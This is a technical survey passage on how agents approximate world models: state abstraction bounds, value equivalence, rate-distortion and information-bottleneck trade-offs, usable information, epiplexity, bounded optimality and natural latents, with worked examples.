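Few states match exactly, so an agent that wants a small model has to merge states that are merely similar. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, use a measure of the cost for tasks that run in episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\eta_R$ be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and let $\eta_P$ be the largest difference in their probabilities of reaching each group, added up over all groups. Then

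$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}} = H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P$$

The best value in the grouped model is within $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ of the true best value, and the value of any policy that uses only the groups differs by at most $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ between the grouped model and the true one. An agent that plans with the grouped model can therefore lose at most $2\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ per episode. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) gives bounds of this kind for four types of approximate abstraction, one of which closely resembles bisimulation.

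The horizon is squared because an error in predicting the next state can affect every later reward. Suppose the two merged states have identical rewards, but the first is one percentage point more likely than the second to lead to group A and one percentage point less likely to lead to group B, so that $\eta_P = 0.02$. With 10 steps, $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ is 1 and the loss is at most 2 out of a possible total reward of 10. With 100 steps, $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ is 100, which is the maximum possible total reward, so the bound gives no guarantee.

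Grouping states by value can work even when the merged states have very different dynamics. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that if the optimal action values of merged histories differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the values computed from the groups are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is at most 0.1. Choosing the action with the highest computed value could then lose 0.2 at each step, or 2 in total, out of a possible 10. The distortion in Dong and colleagues' guarantee also measures differences in value and ignores dynamics.

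If the state is hidden, the agent has to group histories. Subramanian and colleagues call a summary of the history an approximate information state if it is enough to predict, after any action, the expected reward to within $\varepsilon$ and the distribution of the next summary with an error of at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event. The summary doesn't have to be enough to predict observations that affect neither the expected reward nor the next summary.

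A bound on the loss follows from one step of reasoning. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the action values that the agent computes from its summaries, and let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of any summary. The error in an action's value comes from the reward, the prediction of the next summary and the value of that summary, so

$$\Delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma(\delta R + \Delta), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon+\gamma\delta R}{1-\gamma}$$

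The same argument applies to the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do, so the agent loses at most $2\Delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta = 0.001$, $R = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.18.

The definition covers every history, however unlikely, so the bound can be far too pessimistic. In the reset-and-hold world, an agent might cap its count of 1s minus 0s at 3. After ten 1s followed by three 0s, it would give the next reading a 50% chance of being 1, when the true chance is almost 90%. The agent will rarely meet such a history, but the error makes $\delta$ about 0.4, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the bound then exceeds any possible loss.

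Agents that want a worst-case guarantee can use a version without probabilities. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) requires the summary to nearly determine which costs and next summaries are possible. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such summaries has a bounded loss.

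### Value equivalence

An agent can also simplify its model without grouping states. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it on a model that gives the right values, even if that model gets other things wrong. Suppose a function $v$ assigns a value to each state. The Bellman update of $v$ for a policy $\pi$ is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state:

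$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r + \gamma v(s') \mid s\right]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model that treats every scratch card as a \$5 voucher is value equivalent to the real world for functions that are proportional to money. If the agent needs \$8 for a train ticket, however, $v$ is 1 for a prize of at least \$8 and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, the real card is then worth 0.5 and the voucher is worth 0, so the model is no longer value equivalent to the real world once the set includes this function.

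Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and Atari games. MuZero's internal model predicts rewards, values and moves but does not have to reproduce the board or the screen.

How many goals does it take before only the true model is left? Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, treat this as a problem in linear algebra. For each goal $g$, an agent's action values $Q$ satisfy

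$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\bigl[r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)\bigr] = Q(s,a,g)$$

where $V(s',g)$ is the value of the next state. Each goal gives one equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states. For the scratch card, the goal of maximising money only shows that the average prize is \$5. The train goal adds that the chance of \$10 is 0.5. The prizes must average \$5, so the chance of the \$5 prize is zero and the chance of \$0 is also 0.5.

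If the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, a single goal is generally enough to recover a model of it from the agent, because each next state usually has a different value. In a stochastic environment, it is enough to have as many suitable goals as states. In experiments with a grid of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models from agents trained on 1 goal when movement was deterministic, 4 when there was random wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

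### When the goal changes

A grouping fitted to one task may leave out something the next task needs. Suppose the courier has dropped the light because it doesn't affect when to deliver. The door is closed, and someone makes the courier a one-off offer of 4.5 to leave for good. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the light predicts the door as before, staying is worth 4.86 when the light is green and 4.14 when it is red. The courier should refuse on green and accept on red, but it no longer knows the colour.

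Grouping states by value cannot merge the positions in a corridor with a reward at one end, because their optimal values depend on the distance to the reward. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produces much smaller, more specialised models by giving differences more weight in states that a chosen policy visits often. For some policies, the whole task can collapse into a single state, though such a model may be of little use for comparing that policy with another.

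Walsh and colleagues reduce the risk by solving a sample of tasks and keeping every feature that matters in any of them. They note that these features may still be insufficient for a new task if the sample is small or the task is unusual.

The agent may also have kept more than its task seems to require. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the simulated Reacher arm to four different positions, then recovered a model of the arm from the agent's action values. Policies trained only inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching particular velocities, although the original agent was never given a velocity goal. This makes sense because the arm's velocity predicts its next position, just as the courier's light predicts the door. A feature that affected none of the agent's rewards, directly or indirectly, would not affect its action values.

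*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states that a state sufficient for predicting observations need not be sufficient for control, which follows from earlier theory. Suppose the agent will receive a prize that depends on the colour of the burnt playing card, but will never observe the prize. The colour makes no difference to later observations, so the predictive state omits it, even though the agent needs it to choose well. An exact belief state is sufficient for both prediction and control, for any reward that depends on the hidden states.

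### Choosing an abstraction by how well it predicts itself

An agent that must learn its own abstraction needs a way to compare candidates. One popular approach trains a network to predict its own summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself, so that it doesn't use capacity on irrelevant detail. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that choosing an abstraction by this kind of prediction score can lead to permanent mistakes.

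The example has four states. From the start, the agent moves to state $A$ or $B$ with equal probability. In $A$, one action has a small chance of reaching a rewarding state, where the agent then stays. In $B$, only the other action has that chance. Otherwise, the agent returns to $A$ or $B$ at random. The true abstraction distinguishes $A$ from $B$, while a coarser candidate merges them even though they require different actions.

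Suppose the right action succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that merges $A$ and $B$ chooses the right action half the time, so it succeeds on 5% of its steps. Under the merged abstraction, the next label is almost always the same, so its entropy is only about 0.29 bits. Under the true abstraction, the agent also has to predict whether it will land in $A$ or $B$, which is a coin flip, so the average entropy is about 1.18 bits. The merged abstraction therefore scores better because it removes something hard to predict, but an agent using it takes twice as long, on average, to reach the reward.

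More experience doesn't correct the error. An agent using the coarse abstraction is always equally likely to be in $A$ or $B$, so the labels it records look exactly as if they came from a Markov decision process with $A$ and $B$ merged. No test based on those labels can detect the error, and no exploration rule that uses only the labels helps. Having the agent predict rewards as well doesn't help either, because it can predict them perfectly from both abstractions.

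After an initial period, the proven loss is at least $H/128$ per episode, which is less than 1% of the highest conceivable reward. For 100,000 episodes of four steps, at 95% confidence, the initial period lasts about 9,500 episodes. Kandemir and Çelikok say that AI agents found their counterexamples, but the reasoning in this one is simple enough to check by hand.

Predicting the raw observations is a fairer test, because every candidate then has to predict the same thing. But Kandemir and Çelikok show that in active inference, where agents seek information as well as reward, this test can lead an agent to prefer a worse action because that action produces many distinct observations. They recommend scoring the candidates by value, which is also the same target for every candidate. The GOLF algorithm does this, and its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps,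 provided the true abstraction is among the candidates and determines the rewards.

### Success with an inaccurate model

Experiments on trained networks also show that good control and accurate prediction do not always occur together. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests three systems that plan or learn with an internal model: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. The tasks were simple simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a jointed arm. Each model predicted its own internal state several steps ahead, given the actions. The prediction was then scored by how closely it matched the state the model computed from the actual observations, with 100% meaning perfect agreement.

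On the cart task, one version of TD-MPC2 received a single image and the true velocities at the start. Its accuracy score fell from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5.0% after 30, yet it earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned when given the full physical state. With the same inputs, LeWM still scored 94.4% after 30 steps but earned only 195, compared with 757 when given the full state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider explain that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over that period was not enough to plan the whole movement.

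These results come from four training runs per condition on easy tasks, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples, not as a general law. They call a model faithful only if its predictions agree with the true dynamics and it gives every state of the environment a different internal state. An abstraction that merges states fails the second condition even if it loses no reward. TD-MPC2's model may therefore keep what its task requires despite its low score, although the score gives little reason to trust the model with a new task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may contain the predictive information that the explicit model lacks. The method of Letcher and colleagues could test this, since it recovers a model from an agent's values.

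## Approximation under limits on memory and computation

Even a model built for a single task can be too large for the agent, which then has to accept some errors. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed as part of information theory, gives the least information an agent must keep to stay within a given level of error. Let $X$ be what the agent wants to remember and $Z$ what it recalls. A distortion measure $d(X,Z)$ assigns a cost to recalling $Z$ when the truth is $X$. The rate-distortion function is

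$$R(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)]\le D} I(X;Z)$$

where the minimum covers every way of producing $Z$ from $X$ with an average distortion of at most $D$.

Suppose the world is a long string of fair coin flips, and distortion is the share of flips that the agent recalls wrongly. If that share is $D$, the agent's remaining uncertainty about each flip is at most the entropy of an event with probability $D$, written $h(D)$. A fair flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so the agent must keep at least

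$$R(D) = 1 - h(D), \qquad h(D) = -D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

bits per flip, and with long strings it can come as close to this limit as it likes. Since $h(0.11)$ is about 0.5, an agent that stores half a bit per flip can get all but 11% of the flips right. If it stored every second flip and guessed the others, it would get 25% wrong.

An agent makes fewer errors if it stores facts about groups of flips instead of individual flips. With one bit for every three flips, it could store the first flip and guess the other two, for an error rate of 33%. If it instead stores the majority result and recalls all three flips as that result, it makes no errors on two of the eight possible groups and one error on each of the other six, which is 6 errors in 24 flips, or 25%. The lowest possible error rate with a third of a bit per flip is about 17%. The agent can approach it by keeping a list of patterns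 for much longer groups and storing the number of the closest pattern.

### The information bottleneck

Counting wrong flips makes sense only if all flips matter equally. In the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in *The information bottleneck method*, the designer instead names a second quantity $Y$ that the agent cares about. The agent computes a summary $T$ from $X$ alone. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), the summary should be as informative as possible about $Y$ while keeping as little as possible of $X$. One way to write this is to minimise

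$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ is the number of bits of memory that a bit of relevant information is worth.

Suppose an agent sees one of four equally common skies, which lead to rain 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. Remembering the exact sky takes 2 bits and provides 0.405 bits of information about rain. Remembering only whether rain is likely takes 1 bit and provides 0.390, so the second bit of memory adds only 0.014 bits. If the only other option is to remember nothing, the agent should remember nothing when $\beta$ is below about 2.6, whether rain is likely when $\beta$ is between about 2.6 and 70, and the exact sky when $\beta$ is above about 70.

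In the past-to-future form of the bottleneck, $X$ is the agent's history and $Y$ is everything it will observe. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) relates the method to computational mechanics. The predictive state is the smallest summary that loses no predictive information. With a finite $\beta$, the agent can merge predictive states that lead to almost the same predictions, such as those after ten and eleven agreeing readings in the reset-and-hold world. But this form of the bottleneck gives every predictable bit equal weight, so a dishwashing robot would use memory to predict how the wallpaper will look, even though that doesn't help it wash dishes.

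### Deciding what to learn

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply rate-distortion theory to the environment itself. Their agent starts with a prior over Markov decision processes. In posterior sampling, a standard method, an agent draws one environment from its current beliefs before each episode, follows the best policy for that environment and then updates its beliefs. An agent using this method keeps trying to learn everything. In one of the paper's examples, each action affects a long series of tasks at once, and the $n$th task gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. The agent still tries to identify the thousandth task completely, even though that task gives at most 0.001 per step.

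Their algorithm adds a compression step. Before each episode, it computes a simplified environment that keeps as little information as possible about the true one, subject to a limit $D$ on the expected distortion. One version measures distortion by approximate value equivalence. Another uses the largest squared error in the optimal action values. For the second version, the expected total regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

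$$\sqrt{\Gamma K R(D)} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D}$$

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified environment, and the second is the permanent regret from having simplified it. $\Gamma$ is an upper bound on the squared regret per unit of information gained, and $R(D)$ is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose episodes have 10 steps and $\Gamma$ is 100. Suppose also that a full description of the environment takes 10,000 bits, but 100 bits are enough to keep $D$ at 0.0001. Over 100,000 episodes, the bound averages 2.6 per episode for an agent that tries to learn the full environment and about 0.5 for one that learns the simplified environment. Over a billion episodes, the first agent's bound falls to 0.03, but the second agent's never falls below 0.22, however many episodes there are. Simplification therefore helps most when the agent has little time to learn.

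A designer who knows the agent's capacity can instead set $R$ to that capacity and use the same bound to find the smallest $D$ possible at that $R$. The bound assumes that some fixed $\Gamma$ holds in every episode, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof of this to future work.

### The cost of choosing

Even an agent with a small enough model needs effort to choose an action. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe a decision as a change from a default policy $p_0$, what the agent would do without thinking, to a final policy $p$. They assume that the effort of narrowing down a set of options depends only on the probability of what remains, that less probable results take more effort, and that narrowing in two stages takes the same total effort as doing it all at once. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions,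 so reaching a result with probability $q$ takes effort $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln q$. The parameter $\beta$ is higher for agents that can think with less effort.

If option $x$ has utility $U(x)$, the agent's expected utility minus its cost is

$$\sum_x p(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the final policy from the default. To find the best policy, define

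$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

Solving this for $U(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose a commuter habitually takes the main road on 90% of days and a side road on the other 10%. Today the side road is 10 minutes faster, and $\beta$ is 0.22 per minute, so a 10-minute advantage multiplies the odds by 9. The rule turns odds of 9 to 1 for the main road into even odds. Compared with always taking the main road, this saves 5 minutes on average and takes effort equivalent to 2.3 minutes, a net gain of 2.7 minutes. Habit alone would save 1 minute. Choosing the side road for certain would save 10 minutes but take effort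 equivalent to 10.5. If thinking took half as much effort, the commuter would take the side road 90% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the agent always picks the best option, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it follows its default.

Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s, uses a similar penalty. It penalises the agent for the mutual information between the state of the world and its action. This equals the average divergence in Ortega and Braun's formula when the default is the agent's own average behaviour over all states. The main difference is that Ortega and Braun take the default as given, while a rationally inattentive agent in effect has the best default for its world. Suppose an agent earns \$1 for each correct guess about a fair coin flip and pays 33 cents per bit of information about the flip. It does best to buy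 half a bit per flip and be wrong 11% of the time. This is the rate-distortion result again, with distortion measured in money.

Both theories measure how much a decision changes the agent's behaviour, which can differ greatly from the effort needed to reach the decision. If a chess player is initially indifferent between two moves, choosing one counts as a change of at most 1 bit, whether finding the better move takes a second or a year. Ortega and Braun leave to future work how their measure relates to the time and memory that real algorithms use.

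### Information that an observer can use

Shannon's measures ignore computation in the same way. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. With a public-key system such as RSA, an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the original text from the encrypted text and the public key. The encrypted messages therefore have as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the original text does, but they are useless to an observer who cannot break the code.

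Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. Each rule $f$ turns an input $x$, or no input, into a probability for each outcome $y$. The observer's uncertainty is the average surprise under its best available rule:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

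The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is the reduction in uncertainty that $X$ provides:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be able to ignore $X$, so usable information is never negative.

Processing can increase usable information. Suppose a staircase lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be in either position, independently of the other. The two positions together determine whether the lamp is on, but an observer whose rules can use only one switch's position has no usable information about the lamp. If someone adds a label that shows whether the positions differ, the observer has 1 bit of usable information about it.

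Xu and colleagues describe this kind of increase as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing $X$ cannot increase its mutual information with $Y$. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The definition supports this reading. If the observer could do the processing itself and then apply any of its rules, the unprocessed data would already be at least as useful to it, so usable information increases only when the processing does work that the observer cannot.

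Usable information also depends on direction, whereas Shannon's mutual information is symmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known efficient algorithm for ordinary computers recovers the primes from their product. For an observer limited to such algorithms, the primes are therefore much more informative about the product than the product is about the primes.

This measure also clarifies that a probe shows how much information its own family of rules can extract from a network. If that family is limited, usable information can be estimated reliably from data, with an error that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Shannon information, by comparison, is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions.

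### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict but not how much it has to learn in order to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure both. They start from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model of some data is the one that minimises

$$L(H) - \log_2 P(x\,|\,H)$$

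where $L(H)$ is the length of the model in bits and the second term is the length of the data when encoded with its help. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Encoding the record with a fair-coin model takes 1,000 bits. Specifying the coin's bias might take 5 bits and reduce the rest of the code to about 469, so the extra detail is worthwhile. If the coin had landed heads 520 times, knowing the bias would save only about 1 bit, and the fair-coin model would be better.

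Finzi and colleagues borrow an idea from sophistication, a concept in Kolmogorov complexity theory that separates a string's structure from its randomness. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. A record of coin flips has low sophistication because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, which is easy to describe. But sophistication assumes unlimited computation, and no formal system can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

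Epiplexity adds a time limit. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among programs that can both calculate the probability of any data $X$ and generate samples within $T$ steps. The program's length, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it.

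A secure pseudorandom generator can expand a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits, but it looks like a million coin flips to an observer without the time to break the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

No practical method can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 500,000 bits. Their more rigorous method encodes the training of a second network on data generated by the first. It typically gives estimates several times smaller, although the two methods usually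 rank datasets similarly.

One experiment uses cellular automata that resemble the Game of Life but have a single row of cells. The networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under each of three rules, which are about equally short. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks learned quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, which produces moving structures that collide, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

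In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that first worked out the intermediate rows. With limited computation, direct prediction was better, and its epiplexity grew as the networks became larger and trained for longer. Above a certain level of computation, working through the steps suddenly became better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The less powerful networks probably had to learn many facts about the moving structures, while the more powerful ones could apply the short rule repeatedly. An agent with too little time to run the true laws of its world may therefore need a larger model than an agent that can run them.

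*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. By the definition of epiplexity, however, the code helps this much only if the learner has time to run it or can derive a faster method from it. An agent inside the Game of Life that knows the two-sentence rules but cannot compute a thousand steps ahead would still have to learn about gliders.

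Predicting data can also require more structure than generating it. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences in which the probability of each symbol depended on the previous symbol. They gave a network a table of these probabilities, sometimes with parts missing. With a complete table, the network only had to look the probabilities up, and with no table, it only had to estimate them from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing, because the network had to learn both methods, while the program that generated the sequences only looked the probabilities up.

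In real data, Finzi and colleagues found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random detail. They also trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but increased epiplexity. The network trained on that ordering did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This evidence is encouraging but comes from a single pair of orderings, and Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to a given task.

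### The best program for a machine

Storing and predicting are only parts of what an agent does. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judge the whole agent by the program it runs. For a machine $M$ that can run the programs in a set $\mathcal{L}_M$, a program is bounded-optimal in an environment $E$ if it is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where $V$ is the expected performance of the agent when $M$ runs $l$ in $E$. The environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, so slow thinking lowers $V$.

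Russell and Subramanian contrast this with three other standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which is impossible if choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it began thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best sequence of computations for each decision, which is often harder than making the decision itself.

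Suppose a machine sorts parcels one at a time, and a new parcel passes every second. One program correctly sorts 99% of the parcels it handles but needs two seconds for each, so it misses half of them and correctly sorts only 49.5% of the total. Another program needs one second per parcel and correctly sorts 80%, so it is better on this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the first program would be better because it could handle every parcel and correctly sort 99% of them.

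Bounded optimality does not require the agent to have a world model. Russell and Subramanian deliberately allow for Brooks's view that an agent can act well without one. A model is worth having only if the best program for the agent's machine contains one, and a slow machine may do better with simple reactions.

### The cost of finding the best approximation

Each of these theories defines a best approximation, but finding it may take more resources than the agent has. To store 1,000 coin flips at half a bit each, the simplest method needs a list of about $2^{500}$ patterns. Engineers have designed structured codes that come close to the limit with far less work, but fair coin flips are an unusually simple source. The information bottleneck assumes the joint distribution of past and future is known, but learning it may be most of the agent's problem.

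Arumugam and Van Roy's agent has a similar difficulty. It limits what it tries to learn, but its algorithm still maintains a probability distribution over complete environments, samples from it and recomputes the best compression before every episode. An agent that could do all this would not seem to have a serious memory limit. Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to apply the method to large problems.

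Ortega and Braun discuss the objection that an agent that tried to calculate the best trade-off between utility and effort would face a harder problem than one that simply maximised utility, and that working out how much effort to spend on that problem would be harder still. They answer that the agent draws options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An outside observer uses the formula to describe the result. They prove that the formula's probabilities approach those of this procedure as the number of draws grows, although this is partly because both settle on the best option.

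In one of their examples, an agent draws numbers between 1 and 10, pays 0.02 per draw, and does best to stop after about 35 draws. Calculating that stopping point requires the probabilities of all the draws, just as Simon's house seller needed the probabilities of future offers. If the agent doesn't calculate it, the stopping point must come from something else, such as the agent's designer or luck.

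The time limit in epiplexity covers running the chosen program, including any training it carries out, but not the search for the best program. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimate epiplexity with the best networks they can find, and a better training method might change the estimate.

Bounded optimality deals with the objection best because the agent does not have to find its own program. A designer with a large computer can search for the program once, and the agent can then run it for its whole life. But an exhaustive search takes the same exponential amount of computation as AIXI*tl*, and the designer needs to know enough about the environment to compare the programs. An agent that meets situations its designer did not foresee has to improve its own program with its own resources. Logical induction, a theory of learning with limited computation, sets a weaker standard for such an agent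 by requiring only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from its beliefs.

### The choice of a distortion measure or a machine

All these results also depend on a choice that a person or another process has to make. An agent that stores half a bit per coin flip has an error rate of 11% if every flip matters equally. If only every second flip matters, it can store exactly those flips and make no errors that count. In the information bottleneck, the choice is which quantity $Y$ counts as relevant. In Ortega and Braun's theory, the designer chooses the utilities and the default. If the commuter started from even odds rather than a habit, the same amount of thinking would lead to the side road 90% of the time instead of 50%.

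What a model must preserve can affect how hard the learning problem is. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that requiring a model to be accurate for more policies and value functions never reduces the information it needs. For an agent that learns an exactly value-equivalent model of a finite environment, their regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. If the model only has to preserve the optimal action values, the bound grows roughly with the square root of that number.

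Usable information depends on the predictive family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about something and still be of little use to a predictor that cannot decode it. Epiplexity estimates also depend on the format of the data. When Finzi and colleagues used published scaling results to estimate the epiplexity of images, converting the images into higher-level codes raised the estimate significantly.

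The dependence on a machine is less arbitrary than it may seem, because a physical agent has a machine with a particular speed and memory, so what it can compute is a matter of fact. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which only requires a program to match the best one on sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This makes small differences between machines irrelevant, but running 100 times slower could still be disastrous for an agent that has to act in time.

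The choice of distortion measure depends on what the agent, or its designer, cares about, so no similar fact can settle it. A pilot and a farmer with equally good memories can watch the same sky and remember different things without either being mistaken.

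## Concepts that agents with different models can share

The pilot and the farmer remember different things about the sky, but they can still talk about rain. This requires at least one shared concept. In a formal model, a concept is usually a latent variable, which is not observed but is included to explain the observations. For example, a doctor cannot see an infection directly, but an infection would explain why a patient has both a fever and a cough.

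Two models can make exactly the same predictions with different latent variables. Suppose two neighbours keep daily diaries. Both record whether it rained, and each records whether their own cat came home. The three events are independent, and each has a probability of one half. Alice models the two diaries with a latent variable that contains the rain and the first cat, while Bob's contains the rain and the second cat. Both models give the right probability to every possible pair of entries, yet neither person can work out the other's latent from their own. The philosopher Willard Quine pointed out the same problem in science, where theories with very different internal structures can fit the same observations.

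### Natural latents

Alice and Bob could solve their problem by dropping the cats and using the rain alone. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, show why this works and when a similar solution exists. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observables, such as the two diaries. A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between them if they are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(x_1,x_2\,|\,\lambda)=P(x_1\,|\,\lambda)\,P(x_2\,|\,\lambda)$$

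A latent $\Lambda$ is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent is one that both mediates and is redundant. The rain is a natural latent because both diaries record it and they have nothing else in common. Alice's original latent mediates but is not redundant, since the second diary doesn't mention the first cat.

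The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redundant variable. Given $\Lambda$, the two observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels.

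Wentworth and Lorell use this theorem to work out when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent Bob has chosen. They assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables and that both use latents that mediate. Alice can then be sure if and only if her latent is natural. The theorem shows that a natural latent is sufficient. It is also necessary, because Bob might use the whole first diary as his latent, which makes the diaries independent by leaving no uncertainty about the first. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first diary. Bob might instead use the second diary, so her latent must also be a function of that one, which makes it redundant. Bob's latent need not be a function of Alice's, since his may contain extra details, such as a cat, that she cannot recover from hers.

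An exact natural latent between two observables exists only when some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the observables are independent given this common value. The lamp whose red flashes always come in pairs has such a latent between its past and its future. The latent is the lamp's predictive state, which is whether the number of reds since the last green is even or odd. An observer can compute this state from the past, or from the future alone by counting the reds before the next green, because an odd count means the lamp was halfway through a pair. The past and future are also independent given this state.

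More generally, if an agent's memory predicts the future as well as the full history does, it is a mediator between past and future. The memory therefore determines every natural latent between the two, whatever else it contains.

### Natural latents with errors

Most observables do not match exactly. Suppose the cats are gone and each neighbour records the rain wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the other. Only a constant function of one diary always equals a function of the other, and a constant doesn't mediate. But the diaries are still independent given the rain, and each diary nearly reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error by the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda\,|\,X_i)$, which here is 0.47 bits. They measure the mediation error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model in which the observables are independent given the latent. For two observables, this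 is $I(X_1;X_2\,|\,\Lambda)$, the information they still share once the latent is known.

The theorem then becomes a bound. For a mediator $\Lambda$ and a redundant variable $\Lambda'$,

$$H(\Lambda'\,|\,\Lambda)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\,|\,\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'\,|\,X_1) + H(\Lambda'\,|\,X_2)$$

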